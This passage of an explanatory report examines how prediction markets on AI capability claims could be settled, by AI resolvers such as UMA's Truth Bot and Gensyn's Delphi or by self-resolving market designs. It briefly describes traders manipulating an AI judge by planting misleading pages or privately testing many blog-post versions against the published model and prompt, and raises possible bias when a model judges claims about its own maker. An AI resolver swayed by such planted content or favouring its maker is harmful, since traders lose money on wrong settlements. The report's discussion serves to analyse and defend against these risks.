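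Disputes are so rare that a random sample would consist almost entirely of easy cases, so auditors interested in AI claims should sample AI claims separately and publish a separate error rate for them. That rate would only measure how often the auditors disagreed with the resolver. When the dispute is about what a claim means, another group of experts might disagree with the auditors just as often.

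## AI models as judges

A panel like the one just described would cost about $37,000 per claim. An AI model can read a contract's rules, search the web and return an answer for less than a cent, and AI models already decide every market on one platform. When researchers tested models on past markets, the models' answers matched the official outcome almost every time for sport, but not much more often than a coin toss would for questions about companies.

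### How an AI resolver works

An AI resolver receives the contract's rules, searches for evidence published up to a cutoff date, and returns an answer with its reasons. A venue can combine answers from several models or pass the question to people when the models disagree or report low confidence.

Since March 2025, UMA has run an AI judge called the Optimistic Truth Bot. It answers the same questions as the people who propose answers on Polymarket and posts its answers on X, with no effect on payouts. UMA (2025) explains that a router first sorts the questions by type. If a question is about a price or a score, the bot writes a short program that fetches the number from a data service. For open-ended questions, it uses Perplexity, an AI search service, and deletes any sentence in the reply that lacks a link to a source. An "overseer" program then checks the result and can send the question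 back with a hint, such as a note that a citation is missing. The bot can answer Yes, No, 50–50 or "too early". After four failed rounds, it marks the question "too early", waits five minutes and starts again.

The overseer also rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite one. This catches faulty data about a football score, but it makes the resolver depend on the traders whose bets it is meant to settle. In a thin market, a trader could block a correct No by pushing the price of Yes above 85 cents. The data company Chainlink is building a resolver for subjective questions that combines AI models with data on traders' current offers, according to its *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*. This may create a similar dependence.

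### What the tests measured

| System tested | Questions | Yardstick | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 1,660 large Polymarket outcomes | Polymarket's result | 89.3% |
| UMA's Truth Bot | Over 3,000 live Polymarket markets | UMA's result | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, the best of five models | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | UMA's final ruling | 89.6% |
| Three models voting | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Kalshi's ruling | 83.4% |
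| Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker | 100 questions written by AI | A human expert | 96% |

These percentages are not comparable, because some of the tests used much easier questions than others. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes the GPT-4o test, which they ran for Chainlink. The system was right on 99.7% of sports questions, 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political ones. It had trouble with questions that involved time, such as counting Elon Musk's posts about Dogecoin in March. Every market in the test had over $100,000 in trades, so most of the outcomes had probably been widely reported.

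In its own test, UMA (2025) found that the Truth Bot was right on 99.3% of sports and price markets but only 72% of markets about whether someone would say a particular word. Its overall accuracy was 78%, which rose to 95% when UMA left out the markets that ended in "too early" or 50–50. Much of the shortfall therefore came from caution, and waiting too long does less damage than paying the wrong side.

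UMA compared the 78% with a figure of 98.2% for human proposers. That figure is the share of proposals that nobody challenged, and some of those may have been wrong. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) nevertheless repeats it as the accuracy of human answers.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) paid an expert forecaster to check 100 of their AI system's rulings, which took 13 minutes each. The expert found four mistakes, including two questions that the system had answered but should have voided. The system's three Gemini agents would not have voided any of the project's 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. This is a serious weakness for judging claims about AI, which often depend on whether the evidence qualifies.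 The questions were also unusually easy to resolve, because the researchers had started with 14,073 and kept only those that an AI checker was almost certain another agent could settle.

The Kalshi test covered a wider range of questions. Tarun Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* reports that the models' combined vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions, 79.4% of political questions, 58% of the 50 questions about companies and six of the ten about science and technology. The last two categories are the closest to AI capability claims, though the samples are small.

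The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much stronger and probably misread rules less often, but they still can't find a test log that a company never published.

### What agreement with voters proves

Wen and colleagues asked five models to apply Polymarket's rules to 259 markets that people had disputed. They ran each model three times and took its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final ruling in 232 markets, Qwen Max in 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228. A version of GPT-4o built for web search matched it in only 185.

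The voters may have been wrong in some of these markets. If they were right in 95% of them, DeepSeek's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% (if it repeated all their mistakes) to about 95% (if it repeated none).

The models may also have seen the answer. Wen and colleagues told them in the prompt to use only information from before the vote, but did not filter the search results to enforce this. A model could have copied the ruling from a later news story. Even a model that followed the instruction could have found a clarification from Polymarket, which voters usually follow.

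Timing disputes inflate the score further, because the result is usually obvious by the time the market settles. "Too early" accounted for 54% of the UMA votes counted in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. If the same share of the 259 markets were timing disputes, and DeepSeek got all of those right, it matched the voters in only 77% of the rest. UMA estimates that timing causes more than 80% of disputes, in which case DeepSeek would have matched the voters in fewer than half of the rest. Wen and colleagues did not separate timing disputes from disputes over what the rules mean, so we don't know which estimate is closer, but the 89.6% is little evidence of how well DeepSeek handles the second kind.

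### Several models, one mistake

A majority vote of Kota's three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, was right only 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best model alone. Giving more weight to confident answers raised the vote's accuracy to 83.4%. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote should be right 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

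Part of the reason is that Kota gave all three the same search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. The search returned ten pages that did not mention him as a host, so all three models answered No, but he did host. The models also misread evidence in the same way. Another question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The models found estimates adding up to about $825 billion, but all three answered No because no page confirmed that the bill had become law.

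Kota also had the models debate by reading each other's reasoning and reconsidering, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. He attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but his figures don't support this. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which is far too few to explain a seven-point drop. Their unanimous answers before the debate were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the run without a debate, so most of the gap existed before the debate began.

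Agreement between models is more useful for deciding when to involve people. All three models gave the same answer with high average confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When they split two to one, they were right only 58% of the time. A venue could let models settle the first group and send everything else to human judges. Even then, 12 of the 563 markets settled by the models would have paid the wrong side.

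### Markets that models already decide

An AI model settles every market on Delphi, a platform the company Gensyn launched in April 2026 (The Block, *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, 2026). Each market's creator chooses the model, writes its instructions and names the data sources, and traders can read all of this before they bet.

Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes two kinds of model that market creators can choose. Hosted models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude can search the web, but may give a different answer when run again. Open models run in a controlled environment, where anyone can repeat the calculation and get exactly the same result, but the creator has to look up the evidence and paste it into the prompt. In Gensyn's example, the market is on whether oil will pass $120, the creator enters a price of $107, and the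 model returns No. A repeat run would confirm the calculation even if the creator had entered the wrong price.

The creator, who writes the model's instructions and sometimes supplies its evidence, also has money at stake, though the model does not. Creators earn 1.5% of the trading volume once a market settles, and Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that they keep a position in the market from the money they put in to start it.

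### The case for AI resolvers

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes the case for AI judges in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. (The firm has invested in Gensyn.) He proposes that each contract record the exact model version and prompt on a blockchain before trading starts. The model cannot take a bribe or own voting tokens, and nobody can change the rules halfway through. Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for predictable ones.

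Before trading opens, the venue can also run a fixed model on several hundred past markets with known answers and publish how often it accepts true claims (s in the price formula) and false claims (f). It cannot do this with UMA's voters, because they change from one dispute to the next. The model does have to give consistent answers. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three of Wen and colleagues' runs for 96% of markets, while GPT-4o did so for only 64%.

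Kota puts the Truth Bot's cost at about half a cent per ruling. At that price, a venue could check every proposed answer, which would matter most in markets too small for anyone to challenge one.

But a better judge can't fix bad rules. One of Hall's examples is a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which was settled by the website of the federal personnel office. Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, the office updated its site a day later, and traders who had correctly chosen the 12th lost. A model that followed the criteria would have ruled against them too.

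Gensyn has also calculated how a neutral first answer from an AI model could protect a token vote. Let ε be the chance that the model is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. An attacker needs α of the votes to overturn a correct answer, but only about 1 − α to keep a wrong one in place. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* measures the system's weakness as the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα, which is smallest when α = 1 − ε. With a 5% error rate, the best threshold is 95% and the weakness is 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 5%. If attackers can influence the first answer, the weakness is at least 50%.

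The drawback of this protection is that anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can defend the model's mistakes. The protection also depends on an accurate model. At the 42% error rate that Kota found for questions about companies, the best threshold is 58% and the weakness is about 24%.

### When the claim is about AI

Organisers could use Claude to judge a market on whether Claude proved a theorem without much human help. Anthropic trains Claude, and the training data may include the company's account of the proof. None of these tests reported results separately for questions about a model's own maker, so the size of any bias is unknown. Organisers could check for bias before trading by giving the model the same evidence with the companies' names swapped. They could also exclude models made by the company making the claim and by its competitors, though that would rule out most of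 the strongest models.

Using models from several companies doesn't remove the errors they share. Vass and colleagues warn that models increasingly learn from the same data, and they will also read the same announcements. In December 2024, a search for o3's score on FrontierMath would have found OpenAI's figure almost everywhere. Epoch AI published its much lower score for the public version months later. Three models would probably have agreed on OpenAI's figure with great confidence, and under Kota's rule no person would have checked it.

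Traders could also plant misleading pages. Hall thinks this would be expensive in major outlets but feasible in smaller ones. A technical claim about AI may have only a few pages written about it. Sincere mistakes can also mislead the judge. In the days after the Riemann proof, a search would have turned up widely shared posts insisting that the code did not prove the result.

Publishing the model and prompt helps honest traders see how a claim will be judged, but it also helps attackers. Someone could privately try a hundred versions of a blog post on the same model and publish the one that changes its answer. Market operators could defend against this by naming several acceptable sources in advance, or by publishing a list of possible judges and drawing one at random after trading closes. *Evidence Markets* proposes letting traders stake money to challenge a model's decision, but concedes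 that the model would remain a central point of failure.

AI programs can also trade on Delphi. A trader who runs the judge's model with the published prompt can estimate the ruling directly, so the price may reflect how that model evaluates the evidence more than what the AI system in question can do.

AI resolvers are safest on claims that ordinary software can check. A model could have run the Lean check on the Riemann proof within hours, but it can't test Alpöge's account of how much Claude contributed any better than a journalist can.

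## Markets that pay out without an outside answer

Some claims about AI may never get a decisive test. Nobody can repeat Levent Alpöge's work on the Riemann proof without Claude to find out how far he would have got. A forecast for the year 2100 can eventually be checked, but too late to pay today's traders. For questions like these, economists and computer scientists have designed payments that depend on how people's answers compare with each other rather than with an outcome.

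### Paying people to agree

The simplest version rewards people for giving the same answer. In a 2004 computer game, two randomly paired players saw the same picture and earned points if they typed the same word, which gave researchers a cheap way to label images. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a survey of more than 25 schemes, points out that the game rewards the obvious answer. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. If organisers paid AI experts this way, an expert who had noticed a subtle flaw in a test would do best to keep quiet about it.

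Peer prediction, which Freeman and colleagues used to pay arbiters, tries to reward private knowledge. Suppose a journal editor knows that 20% of submitted papers are good. A reviewer who likes a paper should think it more likely than usual that the next reviewer will like it too. The editor turns each "accept" or "reject" into a forecast of the next reviewer's opinion and pays for the forecast's accuracy. Honest reviewers then earn the most on average, as long as the others are honest and the 20% figure is right. The Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not need that figure because it asks people for their own answer and a prediction of others' answers.

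These schemes have a mixed record with real people. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, players of a simple peer-prediction game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a control group on a flat fee was more honest. But the design favoured the flat fee, because players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate and honesty took no effort. In a later experiment, people could do extra unpaid work to get a clue before guessing which of two boxes was the right one. People paid for matching others did more of this work than people on a flat fee, but less than people who bet on the right answer.

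Tests of the truth serum mostly told people that honest answers would pay best, without explaining why. In one study, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, while a group told that honesty paid said 47%. A third group, which actually had to donate, gave 44%. This is good evidence that people respond to being told that honesty pays, but little evidence that they respond to the payment rule itself.

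Ezra Karger and colleagues had better results in 2021 with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. People who earned money for predicting the forecasts of a skilled panel did almost as well as people paid according to the real outcomes, and better than people with no reward for accuracy. Lehmann notes that the participants may have treated the panel as a stand-in for the truth, which they might not do with ordinary traders.

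### The self-resolving market

Karger then helped design a market that creates its own well-informed panel. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) starts from the idea that an estimate from someone who has seen many other people's estimates is a reasonable substitute for the truth. Its preferred design has five steps.

1. The organiser announces a starting probability.
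2. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and gives a probability, once.
3. After each report, a random draw closes the market with a small probability α.
4. The organiser compares earlier reports with the last one and pays each trader for moving the estimate closer to it.
5. The last k traders receive a flat fee instead.

Let x be a trader's report, y the report just before it and z the last report in the market. With b setting the size of the stakes, the trader receives

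b × [z·ln(x / y) + (1 − z)·ln((1 − x) / (1 − y))]

Suppose b is $100, the market starts at 50%, and each trader has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first trader's evidence supports the claim, so that trader reports 70%. The second trader's evidence also supports it, so the second trader reports 84.5%. If the market later closes at 92.7%, the second trader receives 100 × [0.927 × ln(0.845 / 0.70) + 0.073 × ln(0.155 / 0.30)], or about $12.60. If it closes at 70%, the second trader loses about $6.60. The second trader breaks even if it closes at about 78%.

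An organiser can run this as an ordinary-looking market, with a program that prices shares using the same formula as the psychology replication markets. The second trader buys about 85 Yes shares for $66. Each share pays the closing price of 92.7 cents instead of $1 or nothing, so the trader again makes a profit of about $12.60.

The organiser sets α to 1 / (T + k), where T is the average number of traders it wants to score. With T = 40 and k = 10, α is 2% and the market lasts for 50 reports on average. Because the market stops at random, there is an 18% chance that it closes within the first ten reports, in which case everyone gets the flat fee and the organiser learns very little.

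### Why honest reports pay

Under this formula, a trader earns the most on average by reporting whatever they expect the last report to be. If everyone else is honest, that number is the trader's own honest estimate. Later traders will bring new evidence, but a trader who expects that evidence to raise the estimate on average should already be reporting a higher number.

A lie can still pay if too few people report after it. Suppose the market stands at 70% and a trader has favourable evidence, so the honest report is 84.5%. To pretend the evidence is unfavourable, the trader would report 50%. If the next person has nothing to add, repeats 50% and closes the market, the lie earns $8.70, while an honest report would have earned $5.70. The lie earns more because it moves the estimate further. With one later trader who has independent evidence, the lie earns about $4.00 on average. With two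 such traders it earns about 70 cents, and with three it loses about $2, while honesty still earns $5.70.

Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a trader who believes the probability is 49% reports 99%, and the next trader knows almost nothing. With stakes of $100, the trader would earn about $64 by lying, compared with a few cents for reporting truthfully. Paying the last k traders a flat fee prevents this, because the organiser never scores anyone against a report that comes too soon after their own.

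The proof that honesty pays relies on several assumptions:

- *A common starting belief.* Traders begin with the same probability and agree on how much each kind of evidence should change it. They can then work out from a report what evidence the trader had.
- *Independent evidence.* Once someone knows whether the claim is true, one trader's evidence gives no further clue to another's.
- *Informative evidence.* Every trader knows something useful, and nobody's evidence is close to decisive.
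- *Rational traders with no other interests.* Traders are indifferent to risk, report once and care only about their payment from the market.
- *Enough traders.* Many people with evidence of their own must report after each trader whom the organiser scores.

A formula shows how many are enough. Whatever a trader reports, the gap between their honest estimate and the last report they should expect is at most

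¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the probability of the least likely piece of evidence, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence looks whether the claim is true or false. If the evidence is right 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.917, so 45 later traders are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If the evidence is right only 55% of the time, the sufficient number rises to about 460. Fewer traders might do, but a specialised AI question may not attract 460 informed people.

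### The assumptions applied to AI claims

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet, because people who follow AI read the same posts and papers. Suppose all the traders read one company announcement, of a kind that is right 70% of the time, and each updates the market's estimate as if no one else had seen it. After three traders the estimate is 92.7%, and after ten it is above 99.9%, although the evidence justifies only 70%. If the market then closes, it pays the traders who pushed the estimate up, even if the announcement was false. In a market settled by an outside answer, those traders would eventually lose money.

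Careful traders would not count an announcement again if they knew that others had already used it, but a report is only a number and doesn't show the evidence behind it. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market in which experts also share their evidence by chat, which would make double counting easier to spot. When trading ends, a random draw decides whether Yes or No wins, with the final price as the probability of Yes. On average, this pays the same as settling at the final price. *Evidence Markets* also has traders submit evidence, and tries to limit how much anyone can change the outcome by withholding inconvenient evidence.

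New evidence could correct a shared mistake if the market stayed open long enough. Traders who relied on OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3, for example, would have had to wait four months for Epoch AI's lower one. But the random draw sets the number of reports, not the number of days, so a popular market averaging 50 reports might close within an hour of an announcement. For AI claims, the organiser would do better to admit one or two traders a week. In the blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, Bayesian Investor similarly expects the design to be most useful where later traders will know more than today's but still not enough to settle the question.

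Traders in AI markets also begin with different beliefs. Lehmann notes that published data sets often show such differences on other subjects. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), an otherwise favourable assessment of the design, considers a case with two populations of traders, each with its own shared starting belief. Suppose enthusiasts would report 80% on some AI claim and sceptics 20%, and each camp ignores the other's arguments. A trader who expects the last report to come from an enthusiast 60% of the time does best to report 56%, which matches neither camp's belief.

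The same assessment raises concerns about the last trader's extreme power and the theory's assumption that traders don't care about the outcome. An AI company's employee might care a great deal about a published figure of 95%. If five of the 50 reports come from people who want to distort the result, there is a 10% chance that one of them makes the last report. They can't know in advance which report will be last, so they can't wait and bribe the right person. But anyone who can open extra accounts can raise their chance of making the last report, so the organiser would have to check traders' identities.

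### Do traders only predict each other?

The main objection to these markets is that their payouts have no connection to the facts. *Self-resolving*, a guide to such markets on Manifold, compares them to a Keynesian beauty contest. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would choose. Token voters on Polymarket face the same problem. Astral Codex Ten and UMA both respond that strangers will most naturally settle on the correct answer, but for an AI claim, they may settle on the most widely shared headline instead.

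Srinivasan and colleagues accept that honesty is not the only stable outcome. If traders all expect each other to repeat one number, nobody gains by reporting a different one. They argue that traders would rather be honest, because the market pays only for improving on the previous report and repeating a number earns nothing. Traders could also all swap the meanings of Yes and No and earn as much as they would by being honest, but strangers are very unlikely to arrange that.

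The paper's own proof includes an exception to the reply about repeated numbers. The first trader to move the market to the agreed number does get paid. If a viral post convinces people that the market will end at 99%, the first trader to move it there from 50% earns about $64 of the $69 maximum that the organiser could pay out beyond the flat fees. Later traders earn nothing by agreeing and would expect to lose money by disagreeing. The payment rule therefore discourages lazy agreement but still rewards starting a popular mistake.

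Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet use these schemes in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they make people more truthful is sparse and weak. Many are too complicated for participants to understand, so the payment rules can't guide them. No scheme can fully prevent collusion. Lehmann thinks the usual assumption that everyone starts from the same belief and receives one signal fits data labelling but not harder questions.

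### Experiments without an outside answer

Psychologists once paid traders in an ordinary prediction market at the final prices because the Many Labs 2 replications the traders were betting on took far longer than expected. According to Lehmann, none of the traders objected. The prices had correctly predicted 75% of the replication results.

That success rate is not evidence for self-resolving markets. Traders believed the replications would decide their payouts, so they had the usual reason to forecast the results. They might have traded differently if they had known that final prices would decide payouts instead. The lack of complaints is also easy to explain, since someone who bought at 60 cents and saw the price close at 64 made 4 cents instead of waiting to win 40 or lose 60.

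In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij tests this idea in an experiment and argues that these markets could match ordinary ones. Participants saw random draws from an urn and traded play money on its share of black balls. One group's market paid out according to the true share, and the other's according to its own closing price. The two markets were equally accurate. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this is because traders take the question at face value and bet on what they believe. But Lehmann points out that very few participants passed a comprehension check, so many may not have realised that their market had no outside answer. The draws were also independent of one another, unlike news about AI.

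A smaller 2012 experiment with 78 participants compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market. The self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate. But on yes-or-no questions, none of the three did better than guessing, and the ordinary market was not clearly better either, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well any of them combine real knowledge.

On Manifold Markets, a creator can settle a question at the market's own price. The site's *Self-resolving* guide says that many experiments there have shown this to be a bad idea in general, though it gives no controlled comparison. It adds that the method has worked well enough in many low-stakes markets where the creator promised to step in if the price looked manipulated. Those markets still relied on a human resolver as a backstop. Lehmann proposes running self-resolving markets on play-money sites to see whether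 experienced traders exploit them. The Manifold tests all used simpler versions than the 2023 design, whose creators also call for experiments.

### What the closing price means

The guide recommends two alternatives. A market can settle on the result of a poll, which is harder to manipulate than a price. Or the organiser can run an expensive test with some fixed probability and otherwise refund everyone, much as Replication Markets could pay only on the papers that somebody tested. The random test is the better choice for a claim about a model's score, since somebody could test the model. It can't settle how much Claude contributed to the Riemann proof, because no test for that exists.

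For a question like that, a self-resolving market can at best summarize informed opinion. There is no resolver, so the price formula's s and f no longer apply, and the price is a forecast of what the last trader will believe. Such a summary can still help a funder decide which claims to investigate, or show a historian what well-informed people thought at the time. A survey might provide much the same information for less money, as it nearly did for replications.

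If such a market closed at 84% on "Claude did most of the work", a journalist could fairly report that traders who had followed the story leaned strongly toward Claude. The price would not justify reporting that Claude had done most of the work, or settling a contract on another site. If Anthropic later published the complete record of Alpöge's sessions with the model, reading it for a few hours would provide better evidence than the price.
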